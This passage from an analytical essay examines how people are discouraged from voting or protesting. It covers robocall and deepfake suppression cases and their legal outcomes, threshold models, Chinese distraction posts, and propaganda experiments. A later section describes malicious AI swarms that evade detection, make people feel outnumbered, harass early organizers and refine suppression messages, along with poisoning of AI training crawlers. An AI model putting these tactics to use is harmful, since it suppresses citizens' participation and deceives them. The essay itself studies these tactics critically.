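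Crediting abstention with the whole victory is much harder. The coalition won by 432,026 votes to 285,354, according to IFES's *Election for Trinidad and Tobago House of Representatives*. To account for that margin, the campaign would have had to keep about 147,000 PNM voters at home, which implies turnout of 84% without it. Abstention might have decided a few marginal seats, but the coalition won 29 of 41 and would have kept its majority unless it lost at least nine.

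Manning's defeat also had ordinary causes. Hosein (2010), in *Looking back at the 2010 Trinidad and Tobago general election*, lists a corruption scandal at a state construction company, Manning's public feud with a former minister, and a popular new opposition leader. The opposition had also united, whereas in 2007 one of the coalition's parties had run separately and won about 140,000 votes without gaining a seat.

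Nix was trying to win clients. The UK Information Commissioner's Office examined Cambridge Analytica's files and told Parliament in a 2020 letter that the firm's own staff had worried about their leaders' public claims of influence, though the letter mainly concerned work with US voter data. The documents show that a paid campaign targeted Afro-Trinidadian voters, but only Nix's sales pitch supports the claim that it kept them at home.

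Turnout by constituency and age would be a fairer test of that claim than the national total. In 2025, turnout ranged from 35.20% to 44.39% in seven constituencies that Professor Hamid Ghany lists in the country's northwest, an area associated with the PNM, compared with 53.93% nationally. According to an analysis in the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian, the party had skipped its internal elections and imposed a new prime minister, and its base strongly disapproved. Disappointment with their own party may have discouraged PNM supporters from voting in 2025, the kind of effect Nix claimed a slogan had in 2010.

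### The case for abstaining

Calls to abstain can be sincere, and some are sensible. A citizen who finds both candidates unacceptable may not want to add to either one's mandate. Someone who knows nothing about a contest may reasonably leave the choice to better-informed voters. If the right to vote is a freedom, it includes the freedom not to vote, and citizens may try to persuade one another to abstain.

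Abstaining can also be the most effective way to oppose a proposal. In Italy, a referendum to repeal a law is valid only if more than half of eligible voters take part. Suppose that out of every 100 eligible voters, 45 want repeal and 10 want to keep the law. If all 55 vote, the referendum is valid and the law is repealed, but if the 10 stay home, turnout is only 45% and the law stays in force. An organizer who explains this to the 10 is giving them accurate advice about how to get what they want.

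The argument for a boycott is stronger when an election is rigged. If officials will invent the count, a vote can't change the result, so p is zero, and turning out mainly affects the government's claim to have public consent. Unfair rules can justify a boycott even when the count is honest. In 1984 South Africa's apartheid government held elections for separate Coloured and Indian chambers of parliament while still excluding the Black majority. The United Democratic Front, an anti-apartheid coalition, urged eligible voters to boycott them. Telling those voters they had a duty to take part would have meant asking them to endorse the exclusion.

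Boycotts have drawbacks even when the cause is good. They can hand every seat to the government, and they give up a large opposition vote that may force it to cheat so openly that people notice. Low turnout is also ambiguous, because the records don't distinguish protesters from people who weren't interested. Organizers can reduce this ambiguity by announcing the boycott in advance and saying what reforms would end it. They can also ask people to spoil their ballots, which officials usually count separately. Trinidad and Tobago recorded 2,691 invalid votes in 2010, or 0.4% of those cast, although that figure includes ballots spoiled by accident.

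An opponent can copy a sincere appeal to abstain word for word. Targeting doesn't reliably distinguish the copy from the original, since an opposition leader who calls a boycott also speaks mainly to her own supporters. Her party gives up seats it might have won, whereas a covert operator's side gains from every person who follows the appeal. An AI assistant asked to draft a boycott appeal can't tell from the wording alone whether the requester's side would lose or gain, but disclosing who is behind the appeal lets the audience tell. Readers may still follow a boycott call after learning that it came from a party that will lose seats by it, but few would if they knew the rival party had paid for it.

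## False instructions, threats and the law

A voter who cares about the result and believes in voting may still stay home if the trip seems too long or dangerous. Messages that make it seem so raise her estimate of C, the cost of voting, and range from true warnings about queues to invented threats of arrest. A voter who follows false instructions, by contrast, tries to vote but fails.

Small inconveniences can lower turnout. Los Angeles County merged precincts for California's 2003 recall election, giving some voters a new polling place while others kept their old one. In *Turning Out to Vote*, Brady and McNulty (2011) estimated that the change lowered turnout by 1.85 percentage points. Voting at polling places fell by 3.03 points, but absentee voting rose by 1.18, offsetting more than a third of the loss. Even voters whose new polling place was no farther from home became about two points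 less likely to vote in person, apparently because they had to find it. A false rumour that a polling place has moved could make people do the same searching, even if they then discover that it hasn't moved.

Estimates from other places vary widely. Researchers found that distance had no effect on turnout in North Carolina, but that each extra mile reduced it by 4 to 12 points in parts of Massachusetts and Minnesota. In Vestal, New York, turnout in a school budget referendum fell by about seven points after the district merged its polling places, even though people who vote in such referendums tend to be committed voters. These studies show how much small, real inconveniences affect turnout, but they don't show how much a lie about such inconveniences would affect it, because someone who hears a false rumour can check it.

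### Why unlikely penalties can work

A penalty can keep people at home even if it seems unlikely. The voter described earlier, who votes out of duty, had a net reward of $5.08. Suppose she would give $20,000 to avoid being arrested. If she thinks her chance of being arrested for voting is greater than about 1 in 3,900, the expected cost exceeds $5.08 and she stays at home.

Fear may also change how people judge the odds. Lauren Young tested this in an experiment with 671 opposition supporters in Zimbabwe, reported in *The Psychology of State Repression* (2019). Some did an exercise that made them mildly afraid, while others did a neutral one. The frightened group was much less willing to dissent, both in their answers to hypothetical questions and in their behavior during the experiment. They also became more pessimistic about the risks and prospects of dissent, and less willing to take risks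 in general. A frightening message could therefore raise a voter's estimate of C and make her give it more weight.

Young's participants lived under a government that used violence against its opponents, and she measured their behaviour soon after frightening them. An American who hears a dubious recording in August has weeks to calm down or ask someone about it before voting. Fear probably works best on people who already have reason to expect trouble from the authorities, and those behind the best-known US robocall of this kind seem to have chosen their threats accordingly.

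### The Burkman and Wohl robocalls

In late August 2020, as officials were expanding postal voting because of the pandemic, the political operatives Jack Burkman and Jacob Wohl paid for a robocall that attacked it. The speaker claimed that voting by mail would put people's details in a public database, which police would use to find anyone with an outstanding warrant and credit card companies would use to find debtors. She also claimed that a federal health agency wanted the records to track people for mandatory vaccines. According to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Burkman and Wohl Sentenced for Intimidating Voters in Robocall Case* (2025), the claims were false and nearly 12,000 of the calls went to Detroit numbers. CKOM puts the national total at about 85,000 people, including around 5,500 with New York area codes.

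Listeners learned that Burkman and Wohl were behind the call, but the speaker misleadingly introduced them as founders of a "civil rights organization". Naming the sender protects people only if they know, or can find out, what the sender wants.

At least one person acted on the call. Our Time Press, reprinting a statement by New York's attorney general, describes a voter who suffered severe anxiety and withdrew his voter registration, a much more lasting loss than one missed election. The statement doesn't show how many others changed their plans, or how many went to a polling place instead of voting by post.

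The legal consequences took more than five years and differed by state. In 2022 an Ohio judge ordered the two men to do 500 hours of community service related to voter registration, Newsday reported. In New York, voters, a civil rights group and the state's attorney general pursued a federal civil suit, which Law&Crime described as a Ku Klux Klan Act case, after the 1871 law discussed below. The defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the calls and that there was no evidence they were trying to discourage voting. In 2024 they accepted a $1 million judgment, which would rise to $1.25 million unless they paid at least $105,000 by the end of that year.

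Michigan charged them with crimes in 2020, and they spent years trying to have the charges thrown out. In *People v. Burkman* (2024), the state's Supreme Court upheld the election law but narrowed it to avoid punishing protected speech. When the conduct consists only of otherwise protected speech, the law's catch-all ban on "corrupt means" now applies only if the speaker intentionally lies about voting requirements or procedures to deter or influence a vote. A lower court then found that the alleged conduct met this test. Burkman and Wohl pleaded no contest to voter intimidation, conspiracy and two computer crimes, and on 1 December 2025 a judge sentenced them to a year's probation. The Michigan Department of Attorney General said it had taken no part in the agreement between the defendants and the court.

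### "Vote by text"

On 1 and 2 November 2016, Douglass Mackey used a pseudonymous Twitter account with a large following to share three images falsely suggesting that Hillary Clinton's supporters could vote by text message. The posts threatened nobody. They made voting seem easier, since texting is easier than queueing. A Clinton supporter who believed them would think she had voted by text and stay at home.

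The government charged Mackey under section 241 of the federal criminal code, which makes it a crime for two or more people to conspire to injure, oppress, threaten or intimidate anyone in the exercise of a legal right. Prosecutors relied on a private Twitter group called the War Room, whose members had discussed similar images. Some worried that Donald Trump's supporters might also believe the images and stay at home, a risk with any discouraging message. To avoid this, they pretended that only Clinton voters could use the service.

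The jurors told the judge that they could not agree, but they later convicted Mackey in March 2023, and he received a seven-month sentence. In July 2025 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reversed the conviction and ordered an acquittal (*United States v. Mackey*, 2025). Mackey said he had found the images on 4chan, a public message board, and had never seen the War Room discussion. The War Room group received more than 600 messages a day, only 12 posts in the discussion concerned the scheme, and Mackey had written nothing there for two weeks before he posted the images. The judges concluded that the government had not proved he knowingly joined anyone's plan.

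The judges assumed, without deciding, that lying about how to vote can "injure" people in their right to vote, because Mackey won either way. Both sides accepted that he would not have violated section 241, which requires at least two conspirators, by posting the images on his own. This gap may grow as AI lets one person design, translate and post a thousand false instructions, work that once needed a team.

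The case also shows that others can limit the damage quickly. The Clinton campaign had noticed the images and contacted its texting supplier before Mackey posted any of them. About 5,000 people texted the number, and all but about 100 (2%) received an automatic reply saying that the campaign had not placed the ad. Some of the 5,000 may have texted out of curiosity, and the government presented no evidence that Mackey's posts had tricked anyone out of voting.

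### The cloned Biden voice

On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of residents received a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. The call urged them to save their votes for the November election, said that voting on Tuesday would only help Republicans elect Trump again, and added that their votes would make a difference in November, not in the primary. The first message invented a drawback, since people who vote in a primary can still vote in the general election. The second suggested that voting would help the other side, which would make the benefit of voting (B) negative. The third suggested that voting in the primary was futile.

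Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had written the script. The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the FCC, the US telecommunications regulator, describes how he produced the call. An acquaintance, whom Kramer's father paid $150, made the recording with software from the AI company ElevenLabs. Kramer included "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's, to get people's attention. He made the calls appear to come from a number linked to a former state Democratic chair who was running a campaign to write in Biden's name, and he supplied a list of likely Democratic voters. He asked for the calls to begin at 6:15 p.m. By 7:12 p.m. a calling company had placed 9,581 of them, though he had originally asked for about 25,000.

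The FCC fined Kramer $6 million, or about $626 a call, for displaying a false caller ID with intent to defraud and cause harm. Lingo Telecom, which had put some of the calls onto the phone network, settled with the FCC for $1 million and a compliance plan. The caller ID rule applies regardless of what the caller says, so the FCC did not have to decide whether the words amounted to voter suppression.

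New Hampshire prosecutors did have to show that. A grand jury indicted Kramer on 13 felony charges of voter suppression and 13 lesser charges of impersonating a candidate. He admitted orchestrating the calls, but in June 2025 a jury acquitted him on every charge it considered, as Ramer (2025) reported in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*. His defence argued that the suppression law did not apply because the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned the primary, and that Biden was not a declared candidate in it. Jurors don't give reasons, so we can't tell from the verdict whether they accepted these arguments or what they thought of the message.

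The League of Women Voters and three recipients also sued Kramer and the companies that carried the calls. All three recipients had recognized the voice as fake and voted anyway, so the companies argued that the recipients had suffered no injury. In March 2025, a federal judge in New Hampshire rejected that argument in *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire v. Kramer* because the Voting Rights Act also forbids failed attempts at intimidation. Democracy Docket's *New Hampshire Robocall Voter Intimidation Challenge* reports that two of the companies then accepted a judgment that bars them from intimidating voters and requires measures to stop others from using their services to do so.

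Kramer never appeared in the civil case. In October 2025 a magistrate judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire recommended that he pay each of the three voters $7,500 and that a nationwide injunction bar him from similar calls. His acquittal did not prevent this, because the civil claims used different laws and a lower standard of proof. The court later entered judgment on all four claims. The League of Women Voters called the result a "critical precedent", but it is weaker than that suggests, because a court treats the facts in a complaint as admitted when the defendant doesn't respond, and the magistrate judge assumed without deciding that private citizens may sue under the relevant part of the Voting Rights Act.

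### Immigration agents in the 2026 midterms

Fear of government agents returned in the campaign for the November 2026 US midterms, this time through AI-generated images. The Immigrant Magazine's *Election Disinformation 2026* (2026) reports that Cameron Hickey, head of the National Conference on Citizenship, told a briefing that researchers had documented such images online, showing immigration officers intimidating voters near polling places. The article does not identify who made the images or estimate how many people saw them, and it reports no prosecution or loss of votes.

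These images are harder to police than Kramer's call. Relatives pass them along in WhatsApp groups, often to protect one another, and by then the person who made the picture may be impossible to find. Hickey also warned journalists not to confuse fabricated images with real concerns about immigration enforcement. An accurate report of officers near a polling place could frighten a newly naturalized citizen as much as a fake one, but removing the accurate report would deprive her of information she might want.

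### What the main rules cover

Section 11(b) of the Voting Rights Act forbids anyone to intimidate, threaten or coerce a person, or try to, for voting or attempting to vote. In the New Hampshire case, the judge adopted a test from the New York suit against Burkman and Wohl. A message counts as intimidation if a reasonable recipient who knew the context would see it as a threat of injury meant to deter people from voting. The injury can be economic, legal or a loss of privacy. The sender does not have to be the one who would inflict it; Burkman and Wohl, for example, had no control over the police.

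The companies in the New Hampshire case objected that the cloned call was at most misinformation. The judge replied that it implied a threat, because listeners could take it to mean that voting in the primary would cancel or dilute their vote in November. He also treated the claim that voting would help Trump as threatening. That reasoning is harder to limit, since campaigns routinely warn people that voting a certain way will help an opponent. But he relied on the call's combination of false and misleading statements, and no trial or appeal in the case tested the limits of his argument.

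Some judges have allowed private lawsuits under section 11(b), while others have held that only the US attorney general can enforce it. In 2024 the federal Justice Department defended the plaintiffs' right to bring the New Hampshire suit, according to Newsday. If the narrower view prevails, enforcement will depend on whether the administration in office chooses to act.

The Ku Klux Klan Act of 1871 lets injured people sue when two or more conspirators use force, intimidation or threats to stop a lawful voter from supporting a candidate for federal office. Like section 241, it does not cover someone acting alone. Its clause on supporting candidates also would not protect someone frightened away from a town referendum.

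Neither section 11(b) nor the Klan Act clearly covers a false instruction that contains no threat, such as Mackey's. Since 2007, members of Congress have proposed bans on lies about when and how to vote, but none had become law when the appeal court ruled in his case. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the US Supreme Court remarked that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. Michigan's narrowed law prohibits messages of this kind.

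By 2025 more than half of US states had also passed laws on election deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated images, video or audio. Most require a label or forbid undisclosed fakes of candidates in the weeks before a vote. These laws regulate how someone made a message and whom it depicts, so they don't cover many discouraging messages. Texas's 2019 law, one of the first, covered only video, so it would not have applied to a cloned voice on the phone. A fabricated picture of anonymous immigration officers depicts no candidate, and a plain text message with the wrong election date isn't a deepfake. Such laws can also conflict with free speech. In 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election content on First Amendment grounds.

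Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause "significant harm". A related ban on exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation has the same harm condition.

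A cloned voice that tricks someone into staying at home could satisfy the first conditions. The last is doubtful, because the Act's preamble gives damage to health or financial interests as examples of significant harm, and a lost vote is neither. A lawyer could argue that a group suffers significant harm when it loses its representation, but one person kept from voting would struggle to show such harm. The Act separately classes AI systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, which imposes duties on their makers but does not ban the systems. A general-purpose chatbot that someone uses to influence votes may not count as high-risk.

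### True and gloomy messages

Suppose a campaign sends its opponent's supporters three messages, each of which might lower turnout. One accurately reports a two-hour queue, another accurately reports immigration officers outside a polling place, and the third gives the opinion that nothing will change whoever wins.

The report about the queue is almost certainly lawful in the United States. It describes an inconvenience that a reasonable reader would not take as a threat of injury, and Michigan's law covers only intentional lies. The report about the officers is a less clear case, because truth is not a complete defence to intimidation. An employer who threatens to dismiss workers for voting breaks section 11(b) even if he means it. A court could therefore treat a true report as a threat if the sender worded and targeted it to frighten people. A worried aunt who sends the same report to her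 niece is not trying to frighten her. Judges would have to infer the sender's intent from the circumstances, and they would probably hesitate to punish accurate news.

The opinion that nothing will change carries the least legal risk of the three. It contains no threat or checkable falsehood, and American law gives political opinion its strongest protection. None of the US rules on content described here covers it. Article 5 could in principle, since a technique can be manipulative without being false. For example, an AI system might find out that a user is depressed and keep giving her accurate but discouraging information about politics. If her depression got worse, that might count as significant harm, but the missed vote alone probably would not.

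Rules about how a message is delivered can apply even when its content is legal. New Hampshire law requires a prerecorded political message to identify who is behind it and who paid for it, and forbids callers to misrepresent where a political call comes from. If Kramer had used Biden's voice to say, accurately, that one vote almost never decides a primary, he would still have broken both rules. In February 2024 the FCC also confirmed that its restrictions on artificial voices in phone calls cover AI-generated voices. A campaign that sends the same message under its own name, by a lawful method, breaks none of these rules.

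### When an employer says a union is futile

Under American labour law, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which oversees union elections in most private workplaces, can penalize an employer for telling workers that choosing a union would be pointless. Supervisors and owners at Garten Trucking, a Virginia company, told employees that the business would close if they chose a union, and that choosing one would be futile because the company would not deal with it. The NLRB (2024) found both kinds of statement unlawful. In July 2026 Garten Trucking (2026) asked the Supreme Court to review the board's order that it bargain with the union, but it did not contest the futility finding in the question it posed.

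The employer's power over the outcome explains the difference. A political consultant who tells voters that their votes won't count has no control over whether they do. An employer who tells workers that a union will achieve nothing can make that true by refusing to bargain, so they have reason to hear the prediction as a threat. He may still tell them that the law requires him to bargain but not to agree to the union's demands, which is discouraging but accurate.

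Predictions between those two extremes are harder to classify. In 2023 a labour judge found that Starbucks had unlawfully told workers at its Seattle Roastery that unionizing would be futile and would cost them benefits, according to the law firm Proskauer. In 2024 the NLRB used that case to abandon a 1985 rule that treated as lawful most employer statements about how a union would change relations with management. It announced the change in *Board Restores Prior Standard Governing Employer Statements about Unionization's Impact*. The restored standard, from a 1969 Supreme Court decision, allows employers to predict bad consequences if they base the prediction on objective facts and the consequences are outside their control.

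Employers' lawyers object that the board judges such statements by how workers would understand them and ignores what the employer meant. Littler's *The NLRB Decision on Mandatory Employer Meetings Has Other, Less Obvious Implications* argues that this may conflict with recent Supreme Court rulings on threats and with a clause of the labour statute that protects employers' opinions. The objection would be stronger if regulators applied the board's standard to elections, because they would then decide which pessimistic political forecasts have enough facts behind them. The narrower reason for restricting employers, that they have the power to carry out their threats, also applies to some political speakers. An official who tells a neighbourhood that he will ignore its ballots is in the same position as an employer who says he will not deal with a union.

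## Making people feel outnumbered, distracted or worn out

A campaign can discourage people from acting without giving them a reason not to. It can make them believe that hardly anyone else will act, fill their feeds with other topics, or leave them so unsure of what is true that they stop following politics.

### How one absence can stop a crowd

Many people will join a protest only if enough others have joined first. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or share of others she must see join before she does. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the costs for her. A growing crowd usually lowers the cost, since the police are less likely to arrest any one person, and it can also raise group efficacy.

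Suppose ten warehouse workers all want to walk out over pay. The first will go alone, the second will go once one person is outside, the third needs two people, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. All ten walk out, one after another. Now suppose the manager persuades the second worker to take the day off. The first still walks out, but the third sees only one person outside, so she stays, and so does everyone after her. By persuading one worker, the manager has stopped nine from walking out, eight of whom still want to.

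If he had persuaded the tenth worker instead, the walkout would have lost only her. Persuading a worker chosen at random would shrink the walkout by 5.5 people on average. Discouragement therefore does the most damage when it reaches people who would have acted early, such as organizers.

Granovetter's rule is r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), where r(t) is the share of the group acting at time t and F(x) is the share whose thresholds are x or lower. The crowd stops growing when F(r) = r. With all ten workers available, F(10%) is 20%, because two of them have thresholds of 10% or less. Without the second worker, F(10%) is 10%, so the walkout stops at one person.

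In Granovetter's example, a crowd of 100 people has one person at each threshold from 0 to 99, and all of them end up rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only one person would riot. The average threshold would barely change, so a survey would find almost no difference between the two crowds.

Hiding a participant can be as effective as removing one. If the second worker walks out but nobody inside hears about it, the third worker still counts one person outside and stays inside. Censors, or anyone else who can make a crowd look smaller than it is, can exploit this.

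Real crowds are probably less fragile than those in Granovetter's threshold model. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, point out that Granovetter did not test the model on data, and that it assumes people know exactly when their threshold has been met. They ran simulations in which people occasionally joined too early or held back too long. With an average error rate of about 3%, most of the sensitivity to one missing person disappeared, because someone usually acted on impulse and filled the gap. The stabilizing effect was stronger in larger groups, which suggests that a manager has a better chance of stopping ten workers this way than a government does of stopping a march of thousands.

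### Telling people that few will vote

Voters can't usually watch one another vote, so they rely on reports of expected turnout. A report of low turnout could encourage them to vote, because each vote is more likely to be decisive, but it could also discourage them, because people tend to do what others like them do. For the voter described earlier, who votes out of duty, halving turnout in the election with one million voters would raise pB from about 8 cents to about 17 cents, and even a slight weakening of her sense of duty would outweigh that increase.

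In *Descriptive Social Norms and Motivation to Vote*, Gerber and Rogers (2009) compared the effects of telling people to expect high or low turnout. They tested these messages in phone calls to registered voters before the 2005 election for governor in New Jersey and the 2006 election in California. According to *How social norms increased voting intentions by 7%*, a summary by the behavioural science consultancy The Decision Lab, 76.3% of people who heard the high-turnout script said they were 100% likely to vote, compared with 69% of those who heard the low-turnout script. The difference came from people who voted infrequently.

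Everyone in the experiment heard one script or the other, so the gap between the two groups doesn't establish that news of low turnout discourages people, though it is often taken as evidence of this. News of high turnout may have encouraged people while news of low turnout had no effect. The researchers also recorded only what people said they would do, and did not check who voted.

Later experiments found less evidence that reports of high and low turnout affect voters differently. Gerber and Green's (2017) review of the field describes mailings in a California city election where it made no clear difference whether the letter reported high or low turnout. In Lubbock, Texas, the two kinds of letter worked equally well. In Kenosha, Wisconsin, the high-turnout letter raised turnout and the low-turnout letter had no effect, which fits the idea that only reports of high turnout matter.

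*The Comparative Effectiveness on Turnout of Positively versus Negatively Framed Voter Mobilization* (Gerber, Huber and colleagues, 2017) reports a larger test from the 2014 primaries in Michigan, Missouri and Tennessee, based on calls to 8,263 people who had voted at least once before. Compared with a call about grocery shopping, a message about high turnout raised turnout by 2.4 percentage points and a message about low turnout raised it by 2.2. However, the low-turnout script ended with an appeal to break the pattern and vote, which anyone trying to suppress turnout would leave out.

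One well-meant message did lower turnout. Shortly before the 2008 presidential election, the group Voto Latino sent postcards to young Latinos in Colorado who rarely voted. Keane and Nickerson (2015), in *When Reports Depress Rather Than Inspire*, found that turnout was 22.5% among people who received no postcard. It was 21.3%, or 1.2 points lower, among those whose postcard mentioned that only 20% of young Latinos had voted in 2006. A third group's postcard added that older Latinos had voted at about twice that rate. Turnout in that group was 0.5 points lower than among people who received no postcard, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

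The postcard and the phone calls may have had opposite results because the postcard described people of the recipient's own age and ethnicity, who are easier to identify with than a state's eligible voters. The postcard's result could also be luck. Keane and Nickerson tested three postcards, and even if none had any effect, at least one would look this strong about 9% of the time. Telling people that others like them don't vote may reduce turnout by about one vote per hundred recipients, but that estimate comes from a single experiment.

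### Changing the subject

Distraction can keep people from acting without changing their beliefs about voting or protest. Someone who would have joined a march if she had thought about it may spend the evening reading about something else. If many people do the same, the march also looks smaller to those who are waiting for others to go first.

The Chinese government's secret social media posts are the best-documented large-scale attempt to do this. The writers are nicknamed the "50c party" after a rumour about their pay. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) found that they almost never argued with the government's critics, although journalists, academics and Chinese internet users had long believed they did.

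King and colleagues began with emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in southeastern China, which an anonymous blogger leaked in 2014. Workers had sent in copies of their posts to get credit for them, and the researchers extracted 43,757 of these posts. More than 200 government agencies had written 99.3% of them. About 80% were cheerleading, such as tributes to revolutionary martyrs, and another 14% offered praise or suggestions without arguing. In a random sample of 200 posts, none argued with a critic or taunted a foreign country.

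To find similar accounts outside Zhanggong, the researchers picked accounts that responded to a county government's page and had ten or fewer followers. In a random sample of 100 counties, 64% of these accounts' posts were cheerleading. The researchers then asked suspected writers, in a friendly private message, whether they had experience of guiding public opinion. Of those who replied, 59% said yes, compared with 57% of the writers already known from the leak and 19% of ordinary users.

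King and colleagues estimate that the government fabricates about 448 million posts a year. The figure is rough because they scaled it up from Zhanggong, assuming that other places post at similar rates. Applying Zhanggong's rate per internet user to the whole country would give about 328 million. They also state that the government wrote about 1 in every 178 posts on commercial sites, but that ratio counts all 448 million posts, more than half of which appeared on government sites. Counting only the 212 million on commercial sites gives about 1 in 380.

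The timing of the posts is the best evidence that they were meant to distract. They came in bursts, often when officials feared unrest. After riots in Shanshan, in Xinjiang, the Zhanggong office circulated an email at 5:30 p.m. highlighting three popular posts about the violence. By 8 p.m. it was reporting hundreds of new posts on subjects such as local economic development. The same researchers had earlier found that Chinese censors tolerate a good deal of criticism but remove discussion that could bring people onto the streets. Both policies are designed to prevent collective action and largely leave opinions alone.

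But King and colleagues could not measure how distracting the posts were, or whether anyone stayed home because of them. Cheerful slogans are also an easy way for officials to complete an assignment, so the content may reflect the writers' convenience as well as the government's strategy.

### Propaganda that nobody believes

Propaganda can discourage people even when they recognize and dislike it. The political scientist Haifeng Huang argued in *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015) that crude propaganda demonstrates a state's strength. Only a powerful government can make a whole country sit through a news programme that many viewers ridicule. A citizen who laughs at it may still conclude that opposing such a government is dangerous, and that her neighbours think so too. The secret posts in Zhanggong can send this signal only if readers realize who wrote them.

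In *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (2018), Huang tested such propaganda on 598 Chinese internet users. Some read a gushing poem about President Xi Jinping, some a vicious editorial about a businessman who had criticized him, and some a report that 95% of overseas viewers had enjoyed a widely mocked television gala. A control group read none of these. Taken together, the three messages worsened people's opinion of China and its government and made them more interested in moving abroad. But they also lowered willingness to protest by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1. A researcher who measured only opinions would have concluded that the propaganda had backfired.

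The gala report had no clear effect on opinions. It lowered willingness to protest by 0.059, but that result was only weakly significant. Huang relied on what people said about protesting, and reminding them of the state's reach may have made them more careful about what they admitted, although they were frank enough to criticize the government. He also reported no measure of how strong they thought the state was, so the signalling explanation is an inference.

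Beliefs about other people may discourage protest more than fear of the state does. If a citizen thinks propaganda has convinced everyone else, she will expect too few people to protest for her to join them. Huang and Cruz (2022), in *Propaganda, Presumed Influence, and Collective Protest*, found experimental support for this. Their results suggest that propaganda can control dissent more effectively by changing what people expect of others than by influencing them directly.

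### Does fake content make people give up?

Many commentators predict that large amounts of false and synthetic content will wear people down until they trust nothing and drop out of politics. For this to happen, the content must make people distrustful, and that distrust must make them withdraw. Most of the evidence concerns the first step.

Labels that identify content as AI-generated make people more suspicious of it. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found this effect but only limited broader effects. For the small study in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod (2026) gave 40 people news articles with no AI disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Only the detailed disclosure lowered their trust and their willingness to subscribe, but both disclosures made them check sources more often.

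Distrust can also spread to genuine material. A review, *AI-Generated Content in Cross-Domain Applications* (2025), reports that small errors in AI-written health information can damage trust in the institution that publishes it. It also describes a growing "liar's dividend", in which politicians dismiss real evidence as fake because everyone knows that fakes exist. If an official calls genuine footage of a large march AI-generated, people who believe him could underestimate how many others are protesting. No one appears to have measured whether this affects attendance.

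The second step is weaker. Someone who distrusts everything she reads about two candidates may see less difference between them, which lowers B, but her sense of duty doesn't depend on what she reads. Lau's team found that attack ads slightly reduced trust in government without detectably reducing turnout. Russia's 2016 influence operation on Twitter aimed partly to spread distrust, and *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. However, that operation reached few people, and 1% of users saw 70% of its content. The claim that synthetic content drives citizens out of politics is still conjecture.

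### What AI swarms could add

Schroeder's team warned in *Science* in 2026 that AI could remove the limits on such operations. They define a malicious swarm as a group of AI-controlled accounts that keep their own identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, and adapt as people respond. A swarm needs little human supervision and can work across several platforms. Older networks of fake accounts could be detected because they posted similar text at similar times, a pattern that a swarm can avoid.

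The most direct use of an AI swarm would be to make people feel outnumbered. Thousands of apparently unconnected accounts could post that their owners are skipping the election, or that nobody in their town is going to the march. A swarm could also harass the journalists and dissidents whom others follow. Schroeder and colleagues warn that these people may withdraw from public life before anyone shows that the abuse is artificial. In the threshold model, their withdrawal would remove the people who would have acted first.

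A protest could also look smaller than it is if people mistake real participants for bots. The Chinese case shows how easily people make similar mistakes. Users accused a comedian and a former World Bank chief economist of belonging to the 50c party, and most of the posts they found suspicious were argumentative, unlike real 50c posts.

A swarm would mainly save labour when the goal is distraction. King and colleagues found no sign that bots wrote the Zhanggong posts, which came from staff at more than 200 agencies. Software could produce as many posts in far less time and tailor them to each reader's interests. Automated posts might be worse at intimidating people, though. By Huang's logic, a flood of propaganda frightens citizens because only a strong state could organize it. Once a small group can do the same, the flood will be weaker evidence of the sender's strength.

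Swarms could also add to people's exhaustion by filling feeds with artificial conversation. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some operators may even want people to discover the fakes, because that also spreads doubt. But they expect platforms to resist mass disengagement, which would cost them money, and they note that private groups and trusted news outlets may benefit. They describe all these harms as conditional. They document only parts of the threat, such as deepfakes in the 2024 campaigns and the pro-Russian "Pravda" network, whose duplicated articles seem meant for the web crawlers that collect AI training data. Neither example shows a swarm reducing participation.

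Early experiments suggest that using more accounts doesn't reliably increase influence. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) placed AI agents in groups of people as ordinary members. As the share of agents rose, the strength and content of the group's consensus did not change steadily in one direction. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) used AI agents in place of people and found no reliable advantage in spreading a message across many sources when total exposure was the same. People may respond differently to a crowd of strangers than AI agents do, so the second result is weak evidence of how voters would respond.

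Studies of swarms may also miss discouragement because they measure activity. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), for example, sets out to measure a simulated operation's influence by whether other users adopt its hashtag, engage with its accounts and share its posts. A campaign that persuaded people to stay silent would score low on all three measures.

A swarm's operator would have a similar problem. Schroeder and colleagues imagine AI agents running thousands of experiments an hour to refine voter suppression messages. The operator could see at once which posts people shared, but would have to wait for official records to find out who had not voted, and the messages people share may not be the ones that keep them from voting. Petitions and marches give much faster feedback, because a public signature count or live video of a square would show within minutes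 whether a message was working.

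## What field studies show about lowering turnout

Most field evidence on whether online messages keep people from voting comes from US presidential elections, especially 2016. Records of two operations that year, one Russian and one run by Donald Trump's campaign, suggest that both tried to discourage Black Americans from voting. It is much harder to show that either operation led anyone not to vote.

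### The record of intent

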